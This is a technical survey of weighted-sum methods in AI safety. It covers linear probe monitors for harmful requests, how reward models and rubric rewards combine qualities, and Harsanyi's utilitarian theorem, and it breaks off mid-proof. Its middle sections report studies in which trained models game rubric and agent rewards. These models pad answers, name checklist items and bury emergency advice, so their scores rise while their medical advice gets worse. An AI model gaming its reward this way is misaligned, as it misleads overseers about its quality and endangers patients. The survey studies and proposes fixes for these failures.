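A weighted sum of activations is a sensible default for a monitor. It did very well on unfamiliar harmful requests in the DeepMind study, it needs relatively little training data, and adding products of activations improved results on WildGuardMix by less than one point on average. The layers before the probe have already computed many interactions, and the probe only has to add up the results, so its success doesn't mean that harmfulness is a sum of simple properties of a request.

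Developers can check whether the sum leaves out something important by training an MLP on the same activations and comparing it with the linear probe. For a fair comparison, they should choose the best layer for each probe and include prompts from sources that neither was trained on. They should also examine each category of harm separately, because Gemma's differences on two categories were much larger than its average gain. They should test the sum over tokens separately, using prompts as long as those the monitor will process in use.

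A monitor can pass a request to a classifier that uses more compute when the linear score is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues did this with their best-tested attention probe, sending about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. A linear probe can fill the same role if its mistakes fall mostly among the uncertain cases. The averaged probe's mistakes on long prompts may not, because averaging can produce a score so low that the monitor doesn't treat it as uncertain.

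## Reward models that score answers by a weighted sum

A monitor only needs its weighted sum to fall on the right side of a threshold. In a reward model the size of the score matters too, because training pushes the language model towards the answers that score highest. A linear reward rates an answer on several qualities and adds up the ratings:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of ratings, such as helpfulness and safety, and w gives each quality a fixed weight. A designer may choose the weights, or they may be fitted to many people's comparisons. Developers often combine separate reward models this way, and rubric rewards combine checklist items in the same way. With fixed weights, one more point of helpfulness adds w₁ to the score whether the answer is safe or dangerous.

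### When a sum is correct

In the 1960s and 1970s, decision theorists worked out the conditions for such a sum, using a test based on gambles. Suppose one coin toss yields an answer that is both helpful and safe on heads, and neither on tails. Another yields an answer that is helpful but unsafe on heads, and safe but unhelpful on tails. Both offer a 50% chance of help and a 50% chance of safety. A person's preferences satisfy additive independence if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that, like these, offer the same chances for each quality taken separately.

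Peter Fishburn showed in 1965 that additive independence holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of one function per quality. In the example, indifference means u(both) + u(neither) = u(helpful only) + u(safe only), so the pairwise interaction is zero. A developer who values help only when it is safe would prefer the first toss, and no additive utility can represent that preference.

People also violate the condition in the other direction. In *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, von Winterfeldt (1976) asked subjects to compare even-chance gambles for gasoline and ground beef. They tended to prefer gambles like the second toss, which pay something either way. Yet additive formulas predict people's choices well when no chance is involved. In the earlier experiments that von Winterfeldt reviews, the formulas usually correlated above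 0.8 with people's overall judgements. One explanation is that a sum closely approximates many non-additive preferences if more of each quality is always better. A linear reward's agreement with most human comparisons is therefore only weak evidence that quality is a sum.

A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that a person's preferences among gambles on one quality stay the same whatever the fixed level of the others. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the consequence for two qualities. If each is utility independent of the other, the utility is either additive or multiplicative. With every function scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), both cases fit one formula:

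u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The constant k₁ is the utility of an outcome that is best on the first quality and worst on the second, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse outcome. The last coefficient is the interaction. If a developer rates a helpful but completely unsafe answer at 0.1 and a safe but useless one at 0.3, the interaction is the remaining 0.6, which requires both qualities together. If k₁ and k₂ sum to more than 1, the interaction is negative, as in a logical OR.

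For three or more qualities, the multiplicative form is 1 + k·u = Π(1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ), where the kᵢ determine k. It also requires that trade-offs between certain pairs of qualities not depend on the rest. The additive and multiplicative forms need the same information, one function uᵢ and one constant kᵢ per quality, so a designer could learn about the interaction without asking more questions. Rescaling the constants to sum to 1 would discard what they show about the interaction. Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned this approach into a practical method for eliciting preferences.

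### An answer that no weights choose

Suppose a model is asked how to do something dangerous and can give three answers. Full instructions score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and limited help with precautions scores 4 and 4.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights of 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |

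The third answer never scores highest, whatever the weights, as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. The three answers score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4(w₁ + w₂), and the larger of the first two scores is always at least 5(w₁ + w₂).

On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The best answer or answers are the last ones the line touches as it moves outwards, and changing the weights only changes its slope. If three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third lies below the segment joining the other two, which passes through (5, 5). At least one of the other two therefore has a higher sum than (4, 4) whatever the weights, so the sum never chooses the third answer. If the third answer scored (6, 6), it would lie above the segment, and the sum would choose it whenever helpfulness had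 between 40% and 60% of the total weight. Points with the same product lie on a curve, and points with the same minimum lie on a right angle, and both shapes allow (4, 4) to be chosen over the other two answers.

A developer who adjusts the weights here will therefore see the model jump from one extreme to the other. Adjusting them separately for each prompt has the same limitation, because the argument above applies to any non-negative weights. ArmoRM, a reward model that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, rates 19 qualities and weights them in this way. Giving the first and second answers half the time each would also earn a higher average reward than always giving the third, though half of the answers would be dangerous.

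The product and the minimum also have problems. Two ratings of −5 have a product of 25, the same as two ratings of 5, and the minimum makes sense only if a 4 for safety is comparable to a 4 for helpfulness.

A linear reward assumes that the qualities do not interact and that each extra point of a quality is worth the same as the last. Relaxing only the second assumption can be enough for the third answer to win. For example, adding the square roots of the ratings gives 3.16, 3.16 and 4, and the score is still a sum of one function per quality.

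### Diminishing returns

The Inada conditions in economics describe goods such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece is worth less than the one before, and the first piece is worth an enormous amount to someone who has none. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply a similar curve to a reward before adding it to the others. In the version that worked best, a rating φ with threshold τ becomes

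ln(φ − τ + 1) if φ is above τ, and β(φ − τ) otherwise.

The logarithm flattens the reward for an answer that is already good enough, and a β above 1 increases the penalty for one that isn't. The curve only partly satisfies the Inada conditions, because the penalty has a constant slope instead of growing steeper without limit.

With both thresholds at 0, the three answers score 2.40, 2.40 and 3.22, so the balanced one scores highest. But the threshold matters if one transforms only safety, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did in their experiment. With a safety threshold of 0 and β = 2, the dangerous answer still scores 10 and the balanced one only 5.6. Raising the threshold to 4 changes the three scores to 2, 1.9 and 4, so the balanced answer again scores highest.

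The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model, to write the answers and for the two reward models, which learned to score helpfulness and harmlessness from human comparisons. The baseline was trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the answers against the baseline's. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Change to the harmlessness reward | Wins on harmlessness | Ties on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
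|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above 0, double penalty below | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Double penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

The full transformation made answers less harmful without making them less helpful. The other two rows fit the theory less well. The logarithm alone made the model so evasive that it lost about half of the helpfulness comparisons, won only about 4% and tied the rest, even though flattening the reward for harmlessness should leave it freer to be helpful. The double penalty alone did better than the baseline on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

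Some of the improvement also came from preventing the model from exploiting its reward models. When asked for hot dog toppings, the baseline added a smiley face and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the transformed version suggested onions and garlic powder. Because the baseline weighted the two rewards equally, the experiment doesn't show that a curve works better than giving harmlessness more weight.

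### A sum that acts like AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did compare their transformation with weighted sums, and they derived it from a definition of the goal. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and call another answer "good" on some quality if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The transformed reward is the logarithm of that chance:

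u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The usual training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty strength is 1, optimal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by eᵘ and by a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Since eᵘ is the chance that the answer is good, adding the transformed rewards for two qualities multiplies the two chances. If people's judgements of the two qualities are independent, the product is the chance that the answer is good on both.

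Raw rewards also multiply something, because e raised to a raw Bradley–Terry reward gives the odds of beating the reference. Wang and colleagues compare a balanced answer with a lopsided one:

| | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Product of odds | Product of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

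Training on the raw sum would favour neither answer, but training on the transformed sum favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8. Odds have no upper limit, so very high odds on one quality can make up for failure on another. Probabilities can't do this because they cannot exceed 1.

The choice of reference affects which answer wins, as the weights do in a linear reward. If the three answers' ratings are Bradley–Terry rewards and both references are 2, the balanced answer wins with a score of −0.25 against −2.13. If both references are 10, no answer beats its reference on either quality. The curve is almost straight there, and the balanced answer loses with −12.0 against −10.7. For single rewards, Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but achievable, such as one that beats 85% of the original model's answers.

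They tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small PaLM 2 model. For the weighted sum, they tried nine sets of weights and reported the best. An answer counted as a win if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, both after reinforcement learning and when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling doesn't change the language model, which leaves little opportunity for exploiting the reward model, so the gain there is good evidence for the AND effect. The answers selected by the transformed sum also had more similar scores on the two qualities than those selected by the weighted sum.

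Reinforcement learning also worked better with a single transformed reward than with the raw one, so part of the benefit in that setting doesn't come from combining qualities. The raw rewards encouraged shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both.

Separate reward models don't measure how likely two qualities are to occur together, so the sum of logarithms assumes that they are independent. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each of two qualities, the chance that it is good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, but the sum always gives 25%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure depends on interactions between the judgements. A developer who suspects such interactions would need people to judge both qualities together.

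### A weighted sum of dictionary features

The qualities in φ need not be ones that a designer has named. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. Their Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines two of the sums in this report, a dictionary that describes activations and a linear reward. They build it in two stages:

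1. Train a TopK SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
2. Remove all the layers after the middle one and attach the SAE's encoder. Keep the encoder fixed, and train the remaining layers and one weight per feature on 80,000 human preference pairs.

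The reward is r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the answer and wᵢ is the feature's weight. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts in which it was active. A feature for harmful advice, such as how to hide evidence of theft, has a negative weight. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, as does one for ethical considerations. The examples for the ethics feature include the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so part of its reward may be for a polite ending.

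On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer, the largest SARM (4.3 billion parameters) scored 73.6, the highest in the paper's comparison. A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 72.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. On the safety questions, the largest SARM scored 91.3, below five of the eight other open models, the best of which scored 97.6. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2 overall. Replacing the largest SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialized, trainable layer of the same size lowered its overall score to 68.4, so the dictionary does more than add parameters.

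These results show that a weighted sum of features can grade answers well. Like results from linear probes, they don't show whether quality is additive, because one of SARM's features could represent "helpful and safe" together, and the weighted sum would then include a reward for the combination.

The reward uses the SAE's encoder but not its decoder, so the sum r = Σ zᵢwᵢ is exact even if the decoder's sum reconstructs the activation poorly. Second-stage training also changes the layers below the encoder, and nothing in that stage keeps their activations close to a sum of dictionary directions.

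### What an exact score explains

We may know exactly how much each part of a model contributes to a reward and still know little about what would change that reward. Nadaf's *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, shows this for ordinary reward models. These models compute the score by multiplying the final activation by a weight vector, and the final activation is the sum of what every layer has added to the residual stream. Apart from a normalisation step, the score therefore splits exactly into a contribution from each attention layer and each MLP.

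Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward. For each of the 64 components, the test replaced the activations on the preferred answer with those on the rejected one and recorded the change in score. The sizes of the contributions and effects had an average rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs of answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but all six individual correlations were between −0.445 and 0.125, well below 1.

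For one pair in Skywork, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.60, while patching the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31. Early layers supply the information that all later layers use, but a contribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final score. This alone can produce a large gap between the two measures, without any interaction. For example, if an early layer has no direct effect on the score and a later layer adds three times whatever the early one wrote, the whole contribution is attributed to the later layer, even though patching the early layer changes what the later layer adds.

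Nadaf also found that patching the late MLPs had almost no effect, and suggested that parallel paths compensate. Parallel paths can't compensate for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the weight vector come after it. A simpler possibility is that this MLP contributes about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its activations changes little.

SARM avoids this gap at the level of its features because the only step after them is the weighted sum. Setting one zᵢ to zero changes the reward by exactly zᵢwᵢ. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they increased the weight of a safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to safety questions and left other scores largely unchanged. Because the reward is a sum, the edit affects only answers in which the feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows that the feature is rarely active in other answers.

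From the exact score, an auditor can learn that the harmful-advice feature lowered an answer's reward by 0.2 points, but not why the feature was active or how the reward would change if the writer removed the advice. Deleting a sentence changes the activations in every layer up to the encoder, and in a TopK SAE a weaker feature can then replace one that drops out. To measure the effect of removing the advice, the auditor has to change the text and score it again.

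### Rewards summed over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent often receives a reward at every step and tries to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard setting uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

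One of their examples is a version of XOR. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press a different colour in each. The total reward is one number for the first press plus another for the second. Red–blue and blue–red together contain the same four presses as red–red and blue–blue, so the two pairs of plans have the same combined reward. If both correct plans have the highest possible total, both wrong plans must have it too. A linear probe on two features can't compute XOR for the same reason. This kind of reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the agent's situation includes only its position.

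Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In small random environments, sets of acceptable behaviours were less likely to have such a reward when the behaviours differed more from one another.

As with the probe, adding a variable can solve the problem. If the agent's situation includes the colour it pressed first, the reward for the second press can depend on that colour. A reward model that scores a finished answer already has access to everything the language model wrote, so this limit matters mainly for rewards assigned to each step separately.

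## A medical checklist reward that made answers worse

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and reward a model for getting it right. No program can check medical advice this way, so developers often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for one particular question. A second language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these marks into a reward by taking the weighted share of criteria met:

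r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The reward is linear, with yes-or-no ratings and a new list of qualities for each question. Gunjal and colleagues want the judge to be able to assess each criterion in isolation, so the reward can include an interaction only if a single criterion mentions both parts of it.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidosis too fast can harm him, and the reference answer is about 150. With the weights used in training, the seven criteria total 5.3 points. An answer would score 2.0, or 38%, if it quoted the patient's values, noted that severe acidosis calls for caution, applied the formula and then recommended the full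 780. An answer that only recommended the safe dose would score at most 1.9, or 36%.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic reward, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This judge can give an answer a low score because of a dangerous dose, whatever else the answer gets right, but it isn't required to. They found that the holistic reward gave the best results overall, and they warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle. An advantage of the sum is that it shows how much each criterion contributed.

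Even that advantage shrinks if the judge returns graded scores instead of yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Criteria on which the judge is more decisive therefore count for more. Rescaling the scores to equalise these gaps made the rankings worse in most of their tests with one judge. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets, so they assume that criteria add up.

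### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what a model learns from the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

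Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage, the figure that published work usually reports, would have concluded that training had improved the model's medical advice.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever," and the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The judge marked the reply as failing both physician criteria for this case. The first requires enough urgency and a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The second requires the answer to ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation. In another conversation, the model didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its reply.

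### Why the easy criteria win

Let pᵢ be the chance that the model meets criterion i, wᵢ the weight of that criterion, and W the total weight. The expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / W, so raising pᵢ by one percentage point adds wᵢ/W percentage points to the reward, whatever the other chances are. If their weights are equal, correctly deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance adds as much reward as reminding the patient to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder takes one sentence. A model trained to maximise this reward will therefore probably learn to meet the easy criteria first.

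The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

- Naming a specific checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Naming only the general topic changed the reward by −0.4.
- Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed it by +0.3.
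- Deleting the most important recommendation cost 0.9.
- Paraphrasing the answer added 1.1, which gives an idea of the judge's noise.

A model could therefore drop its most important advice, mention one more item and score about 6 points higher, as long as the two edits affect different criteria.

### Changing one thing at a time

After training, the model's answers were four times as long, which is an obvious possible reason why they got worse. The table shows the results of changing the length limit, the weights and other parts of the training while keeping the medical questions the same. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

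| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
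| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. The new weights tripled the importance of critical criteria and removed credit for formatting and duplicates, but didn't help either.

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the original model. At its strongest setting, it restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage rose only 1.8 points over the untrained model and the answers were nearly as short as before training. At weaker settings, coverage fell and appropriateness barely recovered. The penalty seems to help mainly by keeping the model from learning much.

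The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different developer, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. A judge related to the one used in training gave them 78.0 and 69.8. When comparing pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

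The researchers also trained the model without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate answers released with the rubric collection, each the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, higher than in any of the reinforcement learning runs, and overall HealthBench performance was about the same as ProRubric's. Accuracy fell on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The training questions and a mild selection by rubric score are therefore not enough to cause the damage, though this comparison is looser than the others because imitation also changes which answers the model learns from.

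Changing how the criteria combine gave a clearer result. The grouped version keeps the wording of each question's criteria but sorts them into two to five groups, and the judge gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness (32%), and scoring the unchanged checklist holistically recovered 10.7 (38%). Both methods had higher coverage than the weighted sum, so the gains didn't come from the model learning less.

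### What a group pays for

A group is an AND of its criteria. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i (or, for a criterion that describes something bad, avoids it) and 0 otherwise. Group k has the combined weight Wₖ of its members, and the reward is

R = (1/W) Σ Wₖ · Π qᵢ

where the product runs over the criteria in group k. If the model meets the criteria independently of one another, the expected reward has the same form with pᵢ in place of qᵢ. Differentiating with respect to pᵢ shows what improvement on one criterion is worth:

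(Wₖ / W) · Π pⱼ, taken over the other criteria in the group.

Under the grouped reward, the effect of improving on one criterion depends on how often the model meets the others in its group. Suppose a group has four criteria of weight 1, and the model makes the correct emergency decision 20% of the time but meets each of the other three 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, improving on any of the four raises the expected reward at the same rate, 1/W. Under the grouped reward, the rate is 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times 1/W for the emergency decision and 4 × 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.65 times 1/W for each easy criterion. Within the group, the reward therefore rises fastest when the model improves on the criterion it fails most often.

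On the edited answers, grouping changed the effect of naming an item from +7.3 points to −0.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that many groups already failed in the untrained model's answers, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores any further.

The same problem limits how large a group can be. If the model usually fails two criteria in a group, improving on a third barely raises the reward. When the researchers put the whole checklist into one group, all the answers in about two thirds of the sampled sets got the same reward. GRPO provides no training signal from such a set, because no answer is above the average. Appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5.

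ProRubric, the method the researchers recommend, rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause. The clause denies credit for the whole group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, including one for recognising the emergency. With the failure clauses, an answer lost 5.8 points for recommending an unnecessary test. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. On the fever question, the model trained with ProRubric answered in 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria.

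A strict AND may not be necessary. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and the holistic judge doesn't have to apply an AND. The results are better evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for any particular replacement.

### Limits of the repair

With ProRubric, appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The reward is still a sum across groups, so a model can offset a failed group by passing others, and adding material can still raise its reward. The answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in 67% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

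A moderate KL penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped the weighted sum. It brought ProRubric to 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum. The researchers had set one target in advance for ProRubric's lead under a weak KL penalty and another for its lead under a strong one. ProRubric met only the first.

The weighted sum does less harm in other fields than in medicine. Training with it lowered the score on a common set of four questions (about relevance, fit, redundancy and supported claims) by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. When judging without a rubric, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing. They also preferred its dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly, and they disagreed about science. The writing reward also gave credit for correct material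 nobody had asked for, so this incentive alone doesn't mean answers will get worse. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping or holistic scoring with the original wording recovered at most 3.2. So both ProRubric's grouping and its rewritten descriptions matter in science.

Language models, not clinicians, gave all these scores. On answers that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek's agreement with the physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. For complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. Because the same judge scored every method, its disagreement with physicians affects the exact scores more than the comparison between methods, unless it favours one style of answer.

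### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and suggest a different cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models rated the trained version higher on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but rated the original higher on 78.4% without it. Completeness improved, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse.

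In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. On this view, the rubric fails because it is incomplete, and a model that keeps adding material is doing what the rubric rewards.

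Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they did only one training run per setting. Their reward was also a weighted sum, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of missing criteria from that of bad aggregation. The grouped version of the medical checklist adds no criteria and still recovers a third of the loss, so missing criteria are not the whole explanation.

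They are probably part of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested adding one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was a fifth to a half of the original total. Adding it raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Some improvement is unsurprising because the new criterion is almost the same as the physician criteria, but the result shows that a sum can do better when the rubric covers what matters.

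The plain sum scores 26.0, the added criterion alone gives 34.2, holistic scoring alone gives 36.7, and both together give 44.1. The interaction between the two remedies is 44.1 − 34.2 − 36.7 + 26.0 = −0.8, which is small compared with their separate gains of 8.2 and 10.7. Missing criteria and rewarding each criterion separately therefore look like two largely independent problems. Fixing both still leaves the model 10 points below where it started.

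Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, among about 53,000 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three stronger models refused, the most common error (33%) was accepting a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one. The grouped reward is vulnerable to the same error, because the judge reads the whole group and gives one verdict instead of separate marks that are then multiplied.

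Models can exploit other weaknesses in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced reward hacking by adding known biases to a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops some criteria at random during training to discourage models from tailoring their answers to the training judge. Both problems could arise however the marks are combined.

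Some newer rewards directly limit how much good scores can make up for failures. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the whole reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, penalises a whole category when an agent breaks a strict rule within it. It then takes a weighted average of the categories, so whether good scores elsewhere can outweigh the penalty depends on the size of the penalty and the weights.

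### An agent rewarded for good habits

Compensation can also damage a reward with very few terms. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward had five terms:

reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

F1 measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The three penalties are for using many searches, repeating similar searches and making malformed tool calls. Every term except F1 has a weight.

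Each term counted whether or not the answer was right. An answer that repeated the wrong name from a retrieved passage could therefore earn credit for grounding, and a quick search could keep the penalties low. After 1,000 training steps, grounding was about 88%, the agent made about one search per question, and the training score was around 0.50. But the share of answers exactly matching the correct one had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,300, with answers running into the length limit. Doubling the limit delayed the breakdown by only about 100 steps.

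Verma replaced the sum with a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The factor in front of the brackets is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Good habits now have no value by themselves and matter only through their interaction with correctness. According to Verma, the agent then stopped gaining reward by getting worse at the task.

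The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after ten repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. The other terms were still useful, because with F1 alone the agent made many needless searches and training collapsed. A later run with the ungated sum did not collapse, but it did worse than the gated version. The size of the original fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the project's early evaluations often used only about 36 questions per dataset, and Verma found that nearby checkpoints changed rank on larger tests.

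A gate can also be too strict. If the agent almost never gets an answer even partly right, the factor stays near zero and the agent can't learn to search well from the reward, just as a model gets no credit for a large group of criteria if it always fails one of them. For such tasks, Verma advises training on example answers first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

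## Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being of everyone it affects. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum up an act's good and bad tendencies for each person, but never explained why they should add them. The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), deriving the sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk, none of which requires adding up well-being.

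### The theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. Expected utility theory assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms that lead to this theory:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
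- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the group's ranking does too. His only link between the two was Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is

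W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a fixed weight. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. They can all be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one.

### Why the sum follows

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people, Ann and Bob, works roughly as follows. Let each person's utility run from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best). Let W(a, b) be the group's utility when Ann has a and Bob has b, and set W(0, 0) to 0.

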